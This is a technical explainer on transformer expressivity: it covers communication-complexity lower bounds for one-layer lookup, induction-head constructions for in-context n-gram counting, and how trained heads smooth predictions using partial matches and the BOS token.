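*0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?*

The last earlier question mark is at position 3, and the token after it is 0, which is Alice's second bit. A transformer that solves the lookup task therefore gives Bob his answer.

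To run a one-layer transformer on this string, Bob needs surprisingly little from Alice. The last token is always a question mark, so both of them know the query. The key and value at each position depend only on the token and position there, so Alice can compute the scores and values for all of her bits without knowing Bob's tokens. The output of a head at the last position is

$$\frac{A + B}{Z_A + Z_B}$$

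where *Z*_*A* is the sum of the exponentiated scores of Alice's tokens, and *A* is the sum of their values weighted by those exponentiated scores. *B* and *Z*_*B* are the same for all the other tokens, which Bob knows. Alice only has to send her average value, *A*/*Z*_*A*, and the logarithm of her total, *Z*_*A*. For example, if her average value is 0.75 with a total of 4, and Bob's is 0.2 with a total of 6, the head's output is (4 × 0.75 + 6 × 0.2)/10 = 0.42.

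The average value consists of *m* numbers, where *m* is the width of the embedding. Sanford and colleagues show that if the transformer needs *p* bits of precision, rounding Alice's numbers to 3*p* binary places leaves Bob's result accurate enough. Her message for *h* heads is then at most *Chmp* bits long, for some constant *C*. Since it must be at least *k* bits long, and the string has *n* = 2*k* + 1 tokens,

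$$hmp \ge \frac{n-1}{2C}$$

So with one layer, the product of heads, width and precision must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text, *n*. With two layers, the product can be exponentially smaller, because a constant number of heads, constant width and about log *n* bits of precision are enough as long as the vocabulary has at most *n* tokens.

The argument fails for two layers because the first layer adds Bob's immediately preceding token to the position of each of Alice's bits. Alice can then no longer compute the second layer's keys by herself.

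The lower bound holds even for an alphabet of three symbols, and with any positional encoding. The MLP can be any size, since Bob runs it himself after computing the attention output. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) proves that a similar protocol works for any division of the tokens between Alice and Bob, using 3*m*(*p* + log *n*)*h* bits, which makes it useful for proving many other one-layer lower bounds.

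### What a large single layer can do

The bound applies to the product of width, precision and number of heads, so a single layer could still succeed if any one of them is large enough. High precision is the least realistic option, but in principle one *n*-bit number could encode all of Alice's string, much like the decimal encoding that Svete and Cotterell use for n-grams.

*Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (2024) shows that a single layer cannot solve a related task, even with unlimited precision, if its width and the number of hidden units in its MLP both grow more slowly than every power of *n*. In the hard case, the first token specifies a later position and the network must report the bit there, but the query does not depend on the first token. This result is stronger than Sanford and colleagues' because it allows unlimited precision, but weaker because it limits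 the size of the MLP, which they do not.

Counting heads alone gives almost no information about how hard a single lookup is. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026), in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, prove that *k* heads in one layer without an MLP cannot follow a chain of *k* + 1 lookups, even with unlimited width and precision. For one lookup, this shows only that the layer needs at least one head. They also show that 2^*n* heads can compute any true-or-false function of *n* bits. A single layer can therefore solve the lookup for Alice and Bob's strings at any fixed length, but for 100 bits this construction would use about 10^30 heads.

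*Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup* (Hampe, Strobl and colleagues, 2025) gives a more practical one-layer construction for a closely related task. The prompt contains a dictionary as a list of keys and values, followed by one of the keys, and the network must output that key's value. Each key occurs once in the list, so there are no ties, but the vocabulary of *N* tokens can be as large as the dictionary.

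Their layer has a single softmax head and uses it to send the entire prompt to the last position. For example, let the vocabulary be *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, numbered 1 to 4, and let the prompt be *bdcab*. This means that *b* maps to *d*, *c* maps to *a*, and we want the value for *b*. Each token's score is the logarithm of its number, so after exponentiation the weights are proportional to 2, 4, 3, 1 and 2. The values are one-hot vectors for the positions, so the head's output is the list

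(2/12, 4/12, 3/12, 1/12, 2/12)

which has a separate coordinate for each position. If the residual connection also carries the current token's number, 2, the MLP can work out that the total was 12 and recover the whole prompt. It then does the actual lookup.

This layer has a width of 2*N* + 2, or 2,002 for a vocabulary of 1,000, and its MLP is larger but still polynomial in *N*. Hampe and colleagues adapt the Alice and Bob argument to show that, for one layer, the product of the number of heads, width and precision must be at least (*N* log *N*)/3. Their construction is within a constant factor of this bound. Two layers can do the same task with one head each, a width of 7 and about log *N* bits of precision.

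### When the key and the value share a position

The lower bound depends on the key and its value being separate tokens. If the embedding combines each pair into one position, Hampe and colleagues' construction needs only one layer with one head, a width of 4 and no MLP.

They place the *N* tokens at equal distances around a circle and represent each token by its two coordinates on that circle. The dot product of two tokens is then 1 if they are the same and less than 1 if they are different. Each position uses two numbers for the key and two for the value. The head attends to the position whose key matches the query, and the final layer picks the token closest to the value it finds there. (The query position also matches itself and takes half the weight, but its value is zero, so the construction doubles all values to compensate.)

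This is essentially what the second layer of the induction circuit does once the first layer has done its work. Elhage and colleagues found a natural example in their one-layer models. Their tokenizer encodes *Ralph* as a single token when a space precedes it, but as *R* and *alph* when there is no space. After *R*, some heads attended back to the single-token *Ralph* and predicted *alph*. One layer is enough here because that token contains both the part to match and the part to copy.

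Looking up a token by its position is easy for the same reason. Bhattamishra and colleagues consider prompts that end with a number *p*, where the task is to output the *p*-th token. Each position already holds its own number and its token, so one softmax layer can do this with width and precision that grow only logarithmically with length. A recurrent network, which reads from left to right and keeps a fixed-size memory, needs at least about one bit of memory per token, because *p* comes after all the tokens it could refer to.

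The circular encoding has a weakness with softmax because neighbouring tokens can be very close on the circle. With 1,000 tokens, the correct key scores only about 0.00001 higher than its nearest competitors. Hampe and colleagues therefore add a second circle, on which neighbouring tokens are 88 steps apart. This increases the gap to about 0.0077 but doubles the width to 8. In tests with dictionaries of 100 pairs, all versions of the construction reached 100% accuracy when the temperature was low enough, and versions with more circles did not need temperatures as low.

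### What training finds with one layer

Hampe and colleagues also trained one-layer models on both forms of the dictionary task. When each key shared a position with its value, models of width 4 did no better than chance, although the construction shows that suitable weights exist. At width 8, models that started from the constructed weights reached over 99% accuracy, but models that started from random weights struggled. At widths 16 and 32, models learned the task from either set of starting weights.

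When keys and values were separate tokens, all the one-layer models failed. With dictionaries of 10 pairs from a vocabulary of 20, the best reached 21.7% accuracy. This is probably no better than ignoring the key. If the values are uniformly random, a model that always outputs the most common value in the dictionary would be right about 21.8% of the time. With 100 pairs and a vocabulary of 1,000, accuracy stayed below 1%.

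The general pattern of these failures agrees with the theory, as Hampe and colleagues say, but the lower bound doesn't explain the smaller case, a vocabulary of 20. There it requires only about 29 bits from heads, width and precision combined, and even the smallest model had 128, assuming 32 bits per number.

The same is true of the one-layer model that reached 55% in Bietti and colleagues' experiment. Naming one of 65 characters takes about 6 bits, so Alice would need fewer than 800 bits even if she had to send a character for every second position in a sequence of 256. A single head of width 128 provides more than 2,000 bits even at 16-bit precision.

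Something else must have prevented these models from learning the task. In Hampe and colleagues' experiments, the MLP may have been too small. It had at most 32 hidden units, while their one-layer construction relies on a much larger MLP to do the lookup after attention has delivered the prompt. It's also possible that suitable weights exist at these sizes but training doesn't find them.

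## Counting longer matches with only two layers

An induction head that matches only the current token ignores everything before it. In-context counting of order *k* matches the last *k* tokens instead. With *p* as the current position, it gives token *s* the probability

$$\hat P_k(s) = \frac{\#\{\, j : x_j = s \text{ and } x_{j-r} = x_{p+1-r} \text{ for } r = 1, \dots, k \,\}}{\#\{\, j : x_{j-r} = x_{p+1-r} \text{ for } r = 1, \dots, k \,\}}$$

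where *j* runs from *k* + 1 to *p*. If the last *k* tokens never occurred before, the denominator is zero and the estimate is undefined.

In the string *abaabbabaab*, the last two tokens, *ab*, occurred three times earlier, followed by *a*, *b* and *a*, so order 2 gives *a* a probability of 2/3. Order 1 uses only the final *b* and gives *a* 3/4. The last three tokens, *aab*, occurred once earlier, followed by *b*, so order 3 gives *b* a probability of 1. Order 6 has no earlier match. Longer matches are more specific but rarer, because each extra token multiplies the number of possible contexts by the size of the vocabulary.

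Researchers usually study this function on random Markov chains of order *k*, sequences in which the probabilities of the next token depend only on the last *k* tokens. Each sequence has its own random table of probabilities, so a network has to estimate the table from the prompt and can't store it in its weights. Papers on the subject call the count a "conditional *k*-gram", although it involves *k* + 1 tokens.

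A transformer can compute the count with an order-*k* induction head, whose attention is highest exactly where the preceding *k* tokens match the last *k* tokens of the prompt. If the scores are large enough, averaging over those positions gives the relative frequencies, as it does for order 1. The difficulty is giving every position its preceding *k* tokens before the comparison.

### One head for each token

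*How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) uses *k* heads in the first layer. For order 2, one head copies the token one step back and the other copies the token two steps back. A single head in the second layer then compares the copies with the last *k* tokens of the prompt, one by one, and its score is how many agree. A full match scores *k* and anything else scores at most *k* − 1, so the gap is 1 at every order.

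The construction also works for a more general task, in which each token depends on *k* earlier positions. These positions need not be adjacent, but their arrangement must be the same in every sequence. Nichani and colleagues trained two-layer models on three such arrangements, two with *k* = 2 and one with *k* = 3. Each head learned to attend to one of the *k* positions, as in the construction.

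These were disentangled transformers, which concatenate the outputs of their layers instead of adding them. But D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) found the same layout in a standard two-layer transformer with an MLP and layer normalization. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, they trained it on order-2 chains over five tokens, and one first-layer head copied the previous token while another copied the one before it.

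The drawback is that the number of heads grows with the order. This seemed unavoidable after *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* reported that models with a single head did no better than counting pairs. But in *Transformers on Markov Data*, Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) trained single-head models for longer and found that they learned chains up to order 4 with two layers, and up to order 8, the highest order tested, with three.

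### Packing *k* tokens into one vector

A single head can also fetch all *k* tokens at once if something marks their order. Svete and Cotterell's one-head construction uses one decimal place for each position in the text. Rajaraman and colleagues instead assign decimal places by distance back from the current position, so the number of digits depends only on *k*.

The head gives the last *k* tokens weights in proportion to 1, 3, 9 and so on, with 1 for the newest token and 3^(*k*−1) for the oldest. Softmax produces these weights if the score rises by ln 3 with each step back and is far lower outside the window. To make the weights add up to 1, softmax divides them by *Z* = 1 + 3 + … + 3^(*k*−1). The head's output at position *i* is then

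$$u_i = \frac{1}{Z}\left(e_{x_i} + 3\,e_{x_{i-1}} + \dots + 3^{k-1} e_{x_{i-k+1}}\right)$$

where *e* with a token as its subscript is that token's one-hot vector. For order 2, *Z* is 4. If the last two tokens are *ab*, the coordinate for *a* is 3/4 and the coordinate for *b* is 1/4. Nothing is lost, because a sum of different powers of 3 can be split up in only one way. At order 3, for example, *Z* is 13, and a coordinate of 10/13 must come from 9 and 1, so that token is the oldest and the newest of the three.

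The vector *u* at the last position encodes the context to match. For each candidate position *j*, the vector *v* encodes the *k* tokens before *j* but leaves out the token at *j*, since that is the one to copy. Rajaraman and colleagues compute *u* in the first layer and *v* in the second, each with a single head, and compare them in the third.

A plain dot product can score the wrong context higher than the right one. Multiplied by 4, the vectors for *ab* and *aa* are (3, 1) and (4, 0). The dot product of (3, 1) with itself is 10, but with (4, 0) it is 12. Layer normalization, with each number stored next to its negative, fixes this by rescaling both vectors to length 1. The dot product is then the cosine similarity, which is 1 only if the two vectors point in the same direction. Before rescaling, the coordinates of each context's vector add up to 1, so the vectors for two different contexts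 never point in the same direction, and only an exact match scores 1.

In the example string, the scores from the last position are as follows:

| Position | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tokens before it | *ab* | *ba* | *aa* | *ab* | *bb* | *ba* | *ab* | *ba* | *aa* |
| Cosine similarity to *ab* | 1 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
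| Token to copy | *a* | *a* | *b* | *b* | *a* | *b* | *a* | *a* | *b* |

The three exact matches hold *a*, *b* and *a*, which gives the correct answer of 2/3 for *a*. Positions 1 and 2 don't have two tokens before them, and an extra coordinate in the vectors keeps their scores below the others.

The scores of the inexact matches are a poor measure of similarity. The context *ba* has both tokens in the wrong place, yet it scores higher than *bb*, which has the right newest token. This doesn't matter as long as the exact matches get all the weight. However, D'Angelo and colleagues found that trained models can also use inexact matches, and that on some data they give the newest token more influence than the older one.

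### The cost of a small margin

In the table, the score for *aa* is within about 0.05 of the score for an exact match. If the network multiplies all the scores by 10 before the softmax, the two positions after *aa* still get so much weight that *b* has the highest probability, 52%. Multiplying by 100 instead gives *a* 66.4%, close to the correct two thirds.

The margin shrinks quickly at higher orders. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that the normalized vectors of two different contexts are at least 3^−*k* apart. The gap exists because the oldest place where the contexts differ adds some power of 3 to one token's coordinate in the first context but not in the second. The newer places together add less than half of that power, so they can't cancel the difference.

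However, the cosine falls short of 1 by only half the square of this distance, so the guaranteed margin in the scores shrinks like 9^−*k*. For example, suppose the last *k* tokens are all *a*, and a candidate context differs only in its newest token. The candidate's score is 0.9997 at order 4 and only about 0.00000005 below 1 at order 8.

At any order, the *k*-head construction only has to multiply its scores by about 11.5 to give a single match among 1,000 positions 99% of the weight. With the base-3 encoding, the multiplier needed for this kind of near-match is about 220 at order 2, 35,000 at order 4 and 250 million at order 8. At order 9, the two scores are so close that 32-bit arithmetic rounds both to exactly 1. This already happens at order 5 in the common 16-bit format with 11 significant bits.

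The number of bits therefore has to grow with *k*. Rajaraman and colleagues estimate that, for a text of length *n*, a number of bits proportional to log *n* + *k* is enough to keep the error in the predicted probabilities to about 1/*n*. The *k*-head version needs only about log *n* bits, so the base-3 construction uses one head instead of *k* but needs more precision.

### From three layers to two

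The three-layer construction computes *u* and *v* separately in its first two layers. Ekbote and colleagues (2025) point out in *What One Cannot, Two Can* that two heads in the same layer can compute both, since *v* does not depend on *u*. This leaves two layers, with two heads in the first and one in the second. The paper also shows that the first layer needs only one head, because the MLP between the layers can compute *u* from *v*.

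The windows of *u* and *v* share all but one of their *k* tokens. At position *i*, *v* covers the tokens from *i* − *k* to *i* − 1, and *u* covers those from *i* − *k* + 1 to *i*. To get *u* from *v*, the network has to drop the oldest token, move the others up by one place and add the current one. In the same way, we can turn 472 into 728 by multiplying by 10 to get 4,720, subtracting 4,000 and adding 8.

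In base 3, multiplying *v* by 3 gives its tokens the weights 3, 9, …, 3^*k*, all divided by *Z*. Apart from the last one, these are exactly the weights that the same tokens have in *u*. Removing the oldest token and adding the current one with weight 1 gives

$$u_i = 3v_i + \frac{e_{x_i} - 3^k e_{x_{i-k}}}{Z}$$

At the end of the example string, the two tokens before the final *b* are *aa*, and their vector *v*, multiplied by *Z* = 4, is (4, 0). Tripling this gives (12, 0), and adding the current *b* gives (12, 1). Subtracting 9 from the coordinate of the oldest token, *a*, then gives (3, 1), the correct vector for *ab*.

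The current token is available through the residual connection, so only the oldest token remains to be identified. In *v*, that token has a weight of 3^(*k*−1)/*Z*, which is 3/4 at order 2, 9/13 at order 3, and always more than two thirds. The other tokens together have less than a third, so a coordinate of *v* above one half must belong to the oldest token, however often the others repeat. Ekbote and colleagues subtract a threshold from every coordinate, replace negative results with zero, and use layer normalization to rescale the remaining coordinate to 1.

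Powers of 3 work better here than powers of 2. Powers of 2 would also identify every context, but the oldest token would have just over half the weight and the rest just under half, with a difference that shrinks toward zero as *k* grows. With powers of 3, the threshold keeps a clear margin however large *k* is.

The table compares the constructions. |Σ| is the size of the vocabulary, and the last column leaves out constant factors.

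| Construction | Attention layers | Heads in each layer | Numbers per position | Bits per number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nichani and colleagues | 2 | *k*, 1 | (*k* + 1)(\|Σ\| + *n*) | not stated |
| Rajaraman and colleagues, one head per token | 2 | *k*, 1 | (*k* + 2)\|Σ\| + *k* + 1 | log *n* |
| Rajaraman and colleagues, base 3 | 3 | 1, 1, 1 | about 6\|Σ\| | log *n* + *k* |
| Ekbote and colleagues, two heads | 2 | 2, 1 | 6\|Σ\| + 3 | log *n* + *k* |
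| Ekbote and colleagues, one head | 2 | 1, 1 | 6\|Σ\| + 3 | log *n* + *k* |

In the base-3 versions, the width does not depend on *k*. With GPT-2's vocabulary it is about 300,000, far wider than real models but tiny compared with the 127 trillion coordinates for a stored table of order 3.

Ekbote and colleagues also compare parameter counts. For a vocabulary of 50, texts of 1,000 tokens and order 8, their formulas give about 99 million parameters for the construction of Nichani and colleagues, 1.7 million for the three-layer one and 1.1 million for their own. Most of the 99 million come from the long vectors of the disentangled transformer, not from the extra heads.

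The two layers are attention layers. Between them, the one-head construction has a three-layer MLP with normalization after each layer, or a two-layer one if the network also normalizes its queries and keys. Either is larger than the MLP in a standard transformer layer. Because of the wide gap between one third and two thirds, an ordinary MLP with one hidden layer could compute *u* instead. For each coordinate *c* of *v*, it would calculate 3*c* − 1 and 3*c* − 2, replace negative results with zero, and subtract the second from the first. The result is exactly 1 for the oldest token and exactly 0 for every other token. The network would still have to normalize *u* and *v* separately.

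All these constructions also fix *k* in the weights, but in some sources the number of tokens that matter varies with the context. *Context-tree weighting*, a classic method for such sources, averages over the possible context lengths. According to *Learning Source Structure* (2026), Zhou and colleagues constructed a transformer that implements this method exactly and found that trained models with two or more layers can learn the task.

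### What attention can do without an MLP

The base-3 constructions rely on steps other than attention. Rajaraman and colleagues also study attention-only models, which have no MLPs or layer normalization.

One option is still to use *k* heads. Another is to use one head per layer and more layers. In the first layer, each position adds the token one step back to its own. In the second, it reads from the position two steps back, which already holds two tokens, and so ends up with four. The third layer reads from four steps back and brings the total to eight. A candidate position needs *k* + 1 tokens, the *k* to match and its own, so gathering them takes log₂(*k* + 1) layers, rounded up. One more layer does the matching, which makes four layers for order 7. (The theorem in the paper leaves out this last layer. At order 1 it would allow a single layer of modest width, which the one-layer lower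 bound rules out.)

Their lower bound shows that this is close to the best possible, under one assumption: in every layer except the last, the attention weights depend only on the positions and not on the tokens there. With one head per layer, an attention-only model with *L* layers then can't have an order-*k* induction head in its last layer if

$$L \le 1 + \log_2(k - 2)$$

Two layers therefore fail from order 4 on, three layers from order 6 and four layers from order 10. A two-layer model with *H* heads in its first layer fails whenever *H* is at most *k* − 3, so *k* heads are at most two more than necessary.

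The proof uses an alphabet of two tokens, written as +1 and −1. If the attention weights are fixed, each layer can only compute fixed weighted sums of the tokens. After the first layer, a position holds two such sums, its own token and the head's average. Each later layer can at most double the number of sums, because it keeps the old ones and adds a new mixture of each. A position therefore holds at most 2^(*L*−1) independent sums before the last layer.

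The last *k* tokens can be treated as a corner of a *k*-dimensional cube. For each candidate context, the score has to be highest at the corner that matches it. But if the network holds too few independent sums, it only has a shadow of the cube in fewer dimensions. An ordinary cube's shadow on a wall is usually a hexagon, with six of the eight corners on its outline and the other two inside. The score is linear in the last *k* tokens, and a linear function can't have its only maximum at a point inside the outline. So for some contexts, the exact match can't score higher than every other context.

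This doesn't contradict the two-layer construction of Ekbote and colleagues. Their construction satisfies the assumption about attention, since its first layer always uses the weights 1, 3, 9 and so on, but its thresholds and normalization are not linear. With two tokens in the vocabulary, *u* has only two coordinates, and before normalization all 2^*k* contexts lie on a straight line, where only the two ends can be unique maxima. Dividing each vector by its length moves them onto a quarter of a circle. No point on a circle lies between the others, so each context can be the best match for itself. The two-head version needs no nonlinear step between the attention layers other than normalization.

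The bound applies to order-*k* induction heads, not to counting itself. Rajaraman and colleagues say that a model could in principle count in some other way, although none of their constructions does. The evidence for the assumption is also weakest at higher orders, which matter most because the bound constrains two-layer models only from order 4 up. In a model trained on order-1 chains, the first head put nearly all its weight on the previous token in 100 different sequences. At orders 2 and 3, the attention of some heads varied with the text, which the researchers attributed to unfinished training.

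### What trained models do with one head

The one-head models that learned order 4 with two layers and order 8 with three had MLPs and layer normalization. Under the assumption above, attention-only models of the same depths would reach only orders 3 and 5, respectively. This fits the theory that the parts of the network other than attention help it handle higher orders, but it doesn't explain how they help.

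Ekbote and colleagues examined attention in two-layer, one-head models trained on two-symbol chains of orders 1, 2 and 3. At order 3, the construction puts 8% of the weight on the previous token, 23% on the token two steps back and 69% on the token three steps back. In the trained model's first layer, the average weight also rose over these three steps, then dropped to zero beyond them. For the second layer, the researchers plotted attention on individual random sequences next to the ideal pattern, which puts equal weight on every exact match, and the two closely resembled each other. They judged the fit from the plots and did not give an overall measure.

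The trained model's attention weights rise toward the oldest token, which is evidence that it uses the one-head construction. In that construction, the MLP has to remove the oldest token, and a simple threshold can find that token only if it has the largest weight. A model with two heads could put the most weight on the newest token and work just as well. But attention maps don't show what the MLP does, so we can't tell from them whether the model actually recovers *u* from *v*.

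Trained models probably don't use the exact encoding at higher orders, since at order 8 it would require scores in the hundreds of millions to separate the closest contexts. A trained model may confuse some similar contexts, which adds little to the loss if they are rare or have similar continuations. Its MLPs could also unpack the digits into separate coordinates before the comparison, which would restore the wide gap of the *k*-head version.

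## Partial matches and smoothing in trained induction heads

Exact counting has few earlier matches to use as the context gets longer. In a random text of 64 tokens over five symbols, the last two tokens have typically appeared in that order only two or three times before, and the last four have usually not appeared in that order at all. Exact counting also gives probability zero to any token that hasn't yet followed the current context, so the log loss is infinite if that token comes next.

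The designers of n-gram language models had the same problem and dealt with it by smoothing the counts. D'Angelo and colleagues show that an induction circuit can smooth too, if its attention is less sharp than in the exact constructions.

### Giving weight to partial matches

The construction is the *k*-head version of exact counting with an adjustable multiplier, β, on the scores. A position's score increases by β for each of its preceding *k* tokens that matches the corresponding token in the last *k* tokens of the prompt. When β is small, positions that match only some of these tokens still receive a noticeable share of the attention.

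Softmax exponentiates the scores, so a position that agrees in *m* places has weight e^(β*m*). If *m*_*j* is the number of agreements at position *j*, the head gives token *s* the probability

$$\hat P(s) = \frac{\sum_{j:\,x_j = s} e^{\beta m_j}}{\sum_j e^{\beta m_j}}$$

where *j* runs over all positions that have *k* tokens before them.

For example, let *k* = 2, and let the prompt end in *ab*. Suppose *ab* occurred once before, followed by *c*. At three other positions, one of the two preceding tokens agreed and *d* followed. At five more, neither agreed and other tokens followed. With β = 2, the full match has a weight of e⁴, or 54.6, each half match has 7.4, and each non-match has 1. The total is 81.8, so *c* gets a probability of 0.67. Other values of β give quite different predictions:

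| β | *c* (one full match) | *d* (three half matches) | Other tokens (five non-matches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

At β = 0 the context has no effect, and the head returns the overall frequencies. As β grows, the probability of *c* approaches 1, the estimate from counting only full matches. The two tokens *c* and *d* tie at β = ln 3, about 1.1, where one full match has the same weight as three half matches.

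Partial matching solves only part of the zero-probability problem. A token that has never followed *ab* can now get some probability, but only if it occurs elsewhere in the prompt, because the head can only copy tokens that are there.

### Interpolation and back-off

Two classic smoothing methods combine contexts of different lengths. *Jelinek-Mercer interpolation* mixes the predictions of every order from 0 to *k* in fixed proportions, where order 0 is simply how often each token occurs. Engineers choose the proportions using held-out text. *Katz back-off* uses the longest context that has occurred before and moves to a shorter one only if it has no counts. (The full method also takes a little probability away from the continuations it has seen and gives it to those it hasn't.)

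Soft matching can be rewritten as a mixture of this kind. Let γ = e^β − 1, so a position with *m* agreements has weight (1 + γ)^*m*. For a full match at order 2, this multiplies out to

$$(1+\gamma)^2 = 1 + 2\gamma + \gamma^2$$

The position therefore counts once towards the overall frequencies, once towards each of the two single-token matches, and once towards the two-token match. In the example, γ is about 6.4. The nine positions contribute 1 each, or 9 in total. The five single-token matches, three from the half matches and two from the full match, contribute 5γ, or 31.9. The one two-token match contributes γ², or 40.8. The prediction is therefore 50% order 2, 39% order 1 and 11% order 0.

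These proportions depend on the prompt, whereas those in Jelinek-Mercer interpolation are fixed. If *ab* had never occurred before, the order-2 part would have disappeared, order 1 would have risen to 71%, and *d* would have had a probability of 0.82. The head backs off to shorter contexts without a separate rule. As β grows, it behaves more like Katz back-off, because only the positions with the most agreements keep any weight.

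Soft matching also allows matches with gaps. The classic methods shorten a context by dropping its oldest tokens, so their order-1 prediction uses only the most recent token. Soft matching at order 2 also counts positions where only the older token matches. At order 3, *drank hot tea* and *drank iced tea* match in two places, but either classic method would count only the match on *tea*.

### Pseudo-counts from the BOS token

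A simpler kind of smoothing adds a constant α to every count, as if every possible continuation had already occurred α times. If *N*(*s*) is the number of times *s* has followed the current context, *N* is the sum of these counts, and |Σ| is the size of the vocabulary, the estimate is

$$\hat P(s) = \frac{N(s) + \alpha}{N + \alpha|\Sigma|}$$

With α = 1, this is Laplace smoothing. If the vocabulary has five tokens and *ab* has occurred once, followed by *c*, then *c* gets probability 2/6 and each of the other four tokens gets 1/6.

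An induction head can do this by attending to the BOS token. In the construction of D'Angelo and colleagues, the vector of the BOS token has 1/|Σ| in every vocabulary coordinate, so attending to it adds the same amount to every token. Its score is a constant κ. A full match has weight e^(*k*β), so setting

$$\kappa = k\beta + \ln(\alpha|\Sigma|)$$

makes the BOS token worth α full matches for each token in the vocabulary. If β is also large, the partial matches lose their influence and the result approaches add-α smoothing. In the single-token lookup, the BOS token was a fallback for when nothing matched. Here it always gets some attention, but its share shrinks as full matches accumulate.

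Unlike partial matching, adding a constant α to every count gives some probability to tokens that are nowhere in the prompt. But the constant can be far too large when most continuations never occur. With GPT-2's vocabulary and α = 1, a single observation of *c* would raise its probability to only 2 in 50,258. As Singh (2024) notes in *N-Grams and Language Models*, Laplace smoothing takes too much probability from the continuations that did occur. A smaller α helps, but engineers have to tune it.

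### What the trained models do

D'Angelo and colleagues tested these mechanisms on order-2 chains over five tokens, using two kinds of source. In the *independent* source, each two-token context has its own next-token distribution, drawn independently and uniformly from all possible distributions. Other contexts therefore carry no information about the current one, and Laplace smoothing gives the best possible prediction.

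In the *hierarchical* source, contexts that end in the same token have related next-token distributions. Each token's distribution varies around a common base, and the distribution for each pair of tokens varies around that of the pair's more recent token. If a model knew the more recent token's distribution exactly, the best prediction would give that distribution the same weight as five extra observations of the pair.

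The researchers compared a hand-set disentangled transformer, in which at most the β values were trainable, with a fully trained disentangled transformer and a standard two-layer transformer of width 64. They trained the models only to predict the last token of each sequence and measured the KL divergence between each prediction and the true next-token distribution.

On the independent source, setting β to 100 reproduced exact counting, which did badly on short texts. A hand-set model without a BOS token came close to the optimum with a suitable β, and so did the trained models. This works even though partial matches come from unrelated contexts, because the continuations of many such contexts are roughly uniform when pooled and so act much like a constant pseudo-count. D'Angelo and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the β at which partial matches contribute α per token on average.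 For these chains and α = 1, the formula gives a β of about 1.6 for a text of 32 tokens, 2.0 for 64 and 4.4 for 1,024.

Models with a BOS token also came close to the optimum, even when the hand-set version had very sharp attention. The two mechanisms therefore predict this source almost equally well, so we can't infer from a low KL divergence which one a trained model uses.

On the independent source, trained models without a BOS token spread their attention over full and partial matches, while models with one attended to full matches and the BOS token. On the hierarchical source, where partial matches are informative, the models attended to them even with a BOS token. This is good evidence that attention to partial matches is a learned strategy and not just a failure to make attention sharp enough.

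All three kinds of model performed about equally well on the hierarchical source, and all beat add-α smoothing at every constant tested. The hand-set model matched the standard transformer with only two trainable numbers, one β for each position in the context, which is strong evidence that soft matching is sufficient for this level of performance. Beating add-α smoothing is weaker evidence that the performance is good, because add-α smoothing ignores the shorter contexts that help on this source. The best possible prediction for this source has no simple formula.

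The trained disentangled models gave the most recent token a larger β than the older one. D'Angelo and colleagues suggest that this makes sense because contexts that share their most recent token have related distributions, while those that share only the older one generally have different parents in the hierarchy. They do not prove that the learned values are optimal, and they leave open which values would minimize the training loss for either source.

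In both sources, renaming the tokens doesn't change the probabilities. If the weights of a disentangled transformer start out with the same symmetry (for example, all at zero), idealized training provably preserves it. Given first-layer heads that copy earlier tokens, the second layer can then only test whether two tokens are equal, though it might compare tokens at different distances. This theorem doesn't apply to natural text, where words are not interchangeable.

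It is unclear how far results from models this small apply to larger ones. The disentangled models have no MLPs, so attention does almost all of their computation. In the standard transformer, an MLP could still change the result after the attention step. The copying heads in the trained disentangled model without a BOS token are also weak evidence of what training discovers, because the model started with them. Its second layer was unconstrained, so the matching it learned there is better evidence.

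A more important limitation is text length. On the hierarchical source, the researchers trained separate models at nine lengths, from 32 to 1,024 tokens, so each model could learn a β that suited its own length. A language model has to predict every token in a text, and no fixed β is right for all of them, because full and partial matches accumulate at the same rate. With a five-token vocabulary and equally common contexts, full matches get only about 42% of the attention at β = 2, however long the text becomes. The pseudo-counts from a BOS token don't have this problem, since they stay constant while the matches accumulate. A model could also make its scores grow with position, but these experiments don't test that.

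### When the useful context varies in length

The sources in these experiments all had a fixed order, whereas context-tree weighting also handles *variable-order Markov chains*. In such a chain, the next token after *a* might depend only on that *a*, while after *b* it also depends on the token before *b*. We can draw the contexts (*a*, *ab* and *bb*) as a tree that extends further back in the text where the prediction needs more history. *Context-tree weighting and Bayesian Context Trees* (2022) gives an example with three symbols that looks back up to five tokens, though sometimes only the last three matter. A fixed table of order 5 would need 243 contexts, many of them with identical distributions.

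Context-tree weighting averages over all possible trees up to a maximum depth, giving more weight to those that fit the text well. *On Prediction Using Variable Order Markov Models* (2011) uses the example of the binary string 101011010 with a maximum depth of 2. After the first two symbols, which lack a full context, the string has three 0s and four 1s. Of these seven symbols, the three that follow a 0 are all 1s, and the four that follow a 1 are three 0s and one 1.

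The method adds 0.5 to each symbol's count and calculates the probability of the string under each tree. This probability is 0.0024 if one distribution covers every position (order 0) and 0.0110 if the distribution depends on at least the previous symbol. With equal prior weights, order 0 gets 18% of the final weight and the longer contexts get 82%. Because the string ends in 0, the longer contexts give a probability of 0.875 that the next symbol is 1, while order 0 gives 0.56. The weighted average is 0.82.

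In context-tree weighting, the weights depend on how well each context length has predicted the text so far, whereas in soft matching they depend only on how many positions match. If longer contexts match often but don't improve the predictions, context-tree weighting comes to give them little weight, but soft matching with a fixed β does not.

*Transformers Learn Variable-order Markov Chains in-Context* (Zhou, Tian and Diggavi, 2024) constructs a transformer with *D* + 2 layers that closely approximates context-tree weighting up to depth *D*. Layer 1 copies the last *D* tokens to each position. Layer 2 uses one head per context length to collect next-token frequencies. The remaining *D* layers compute the weights, starting with the longest context.

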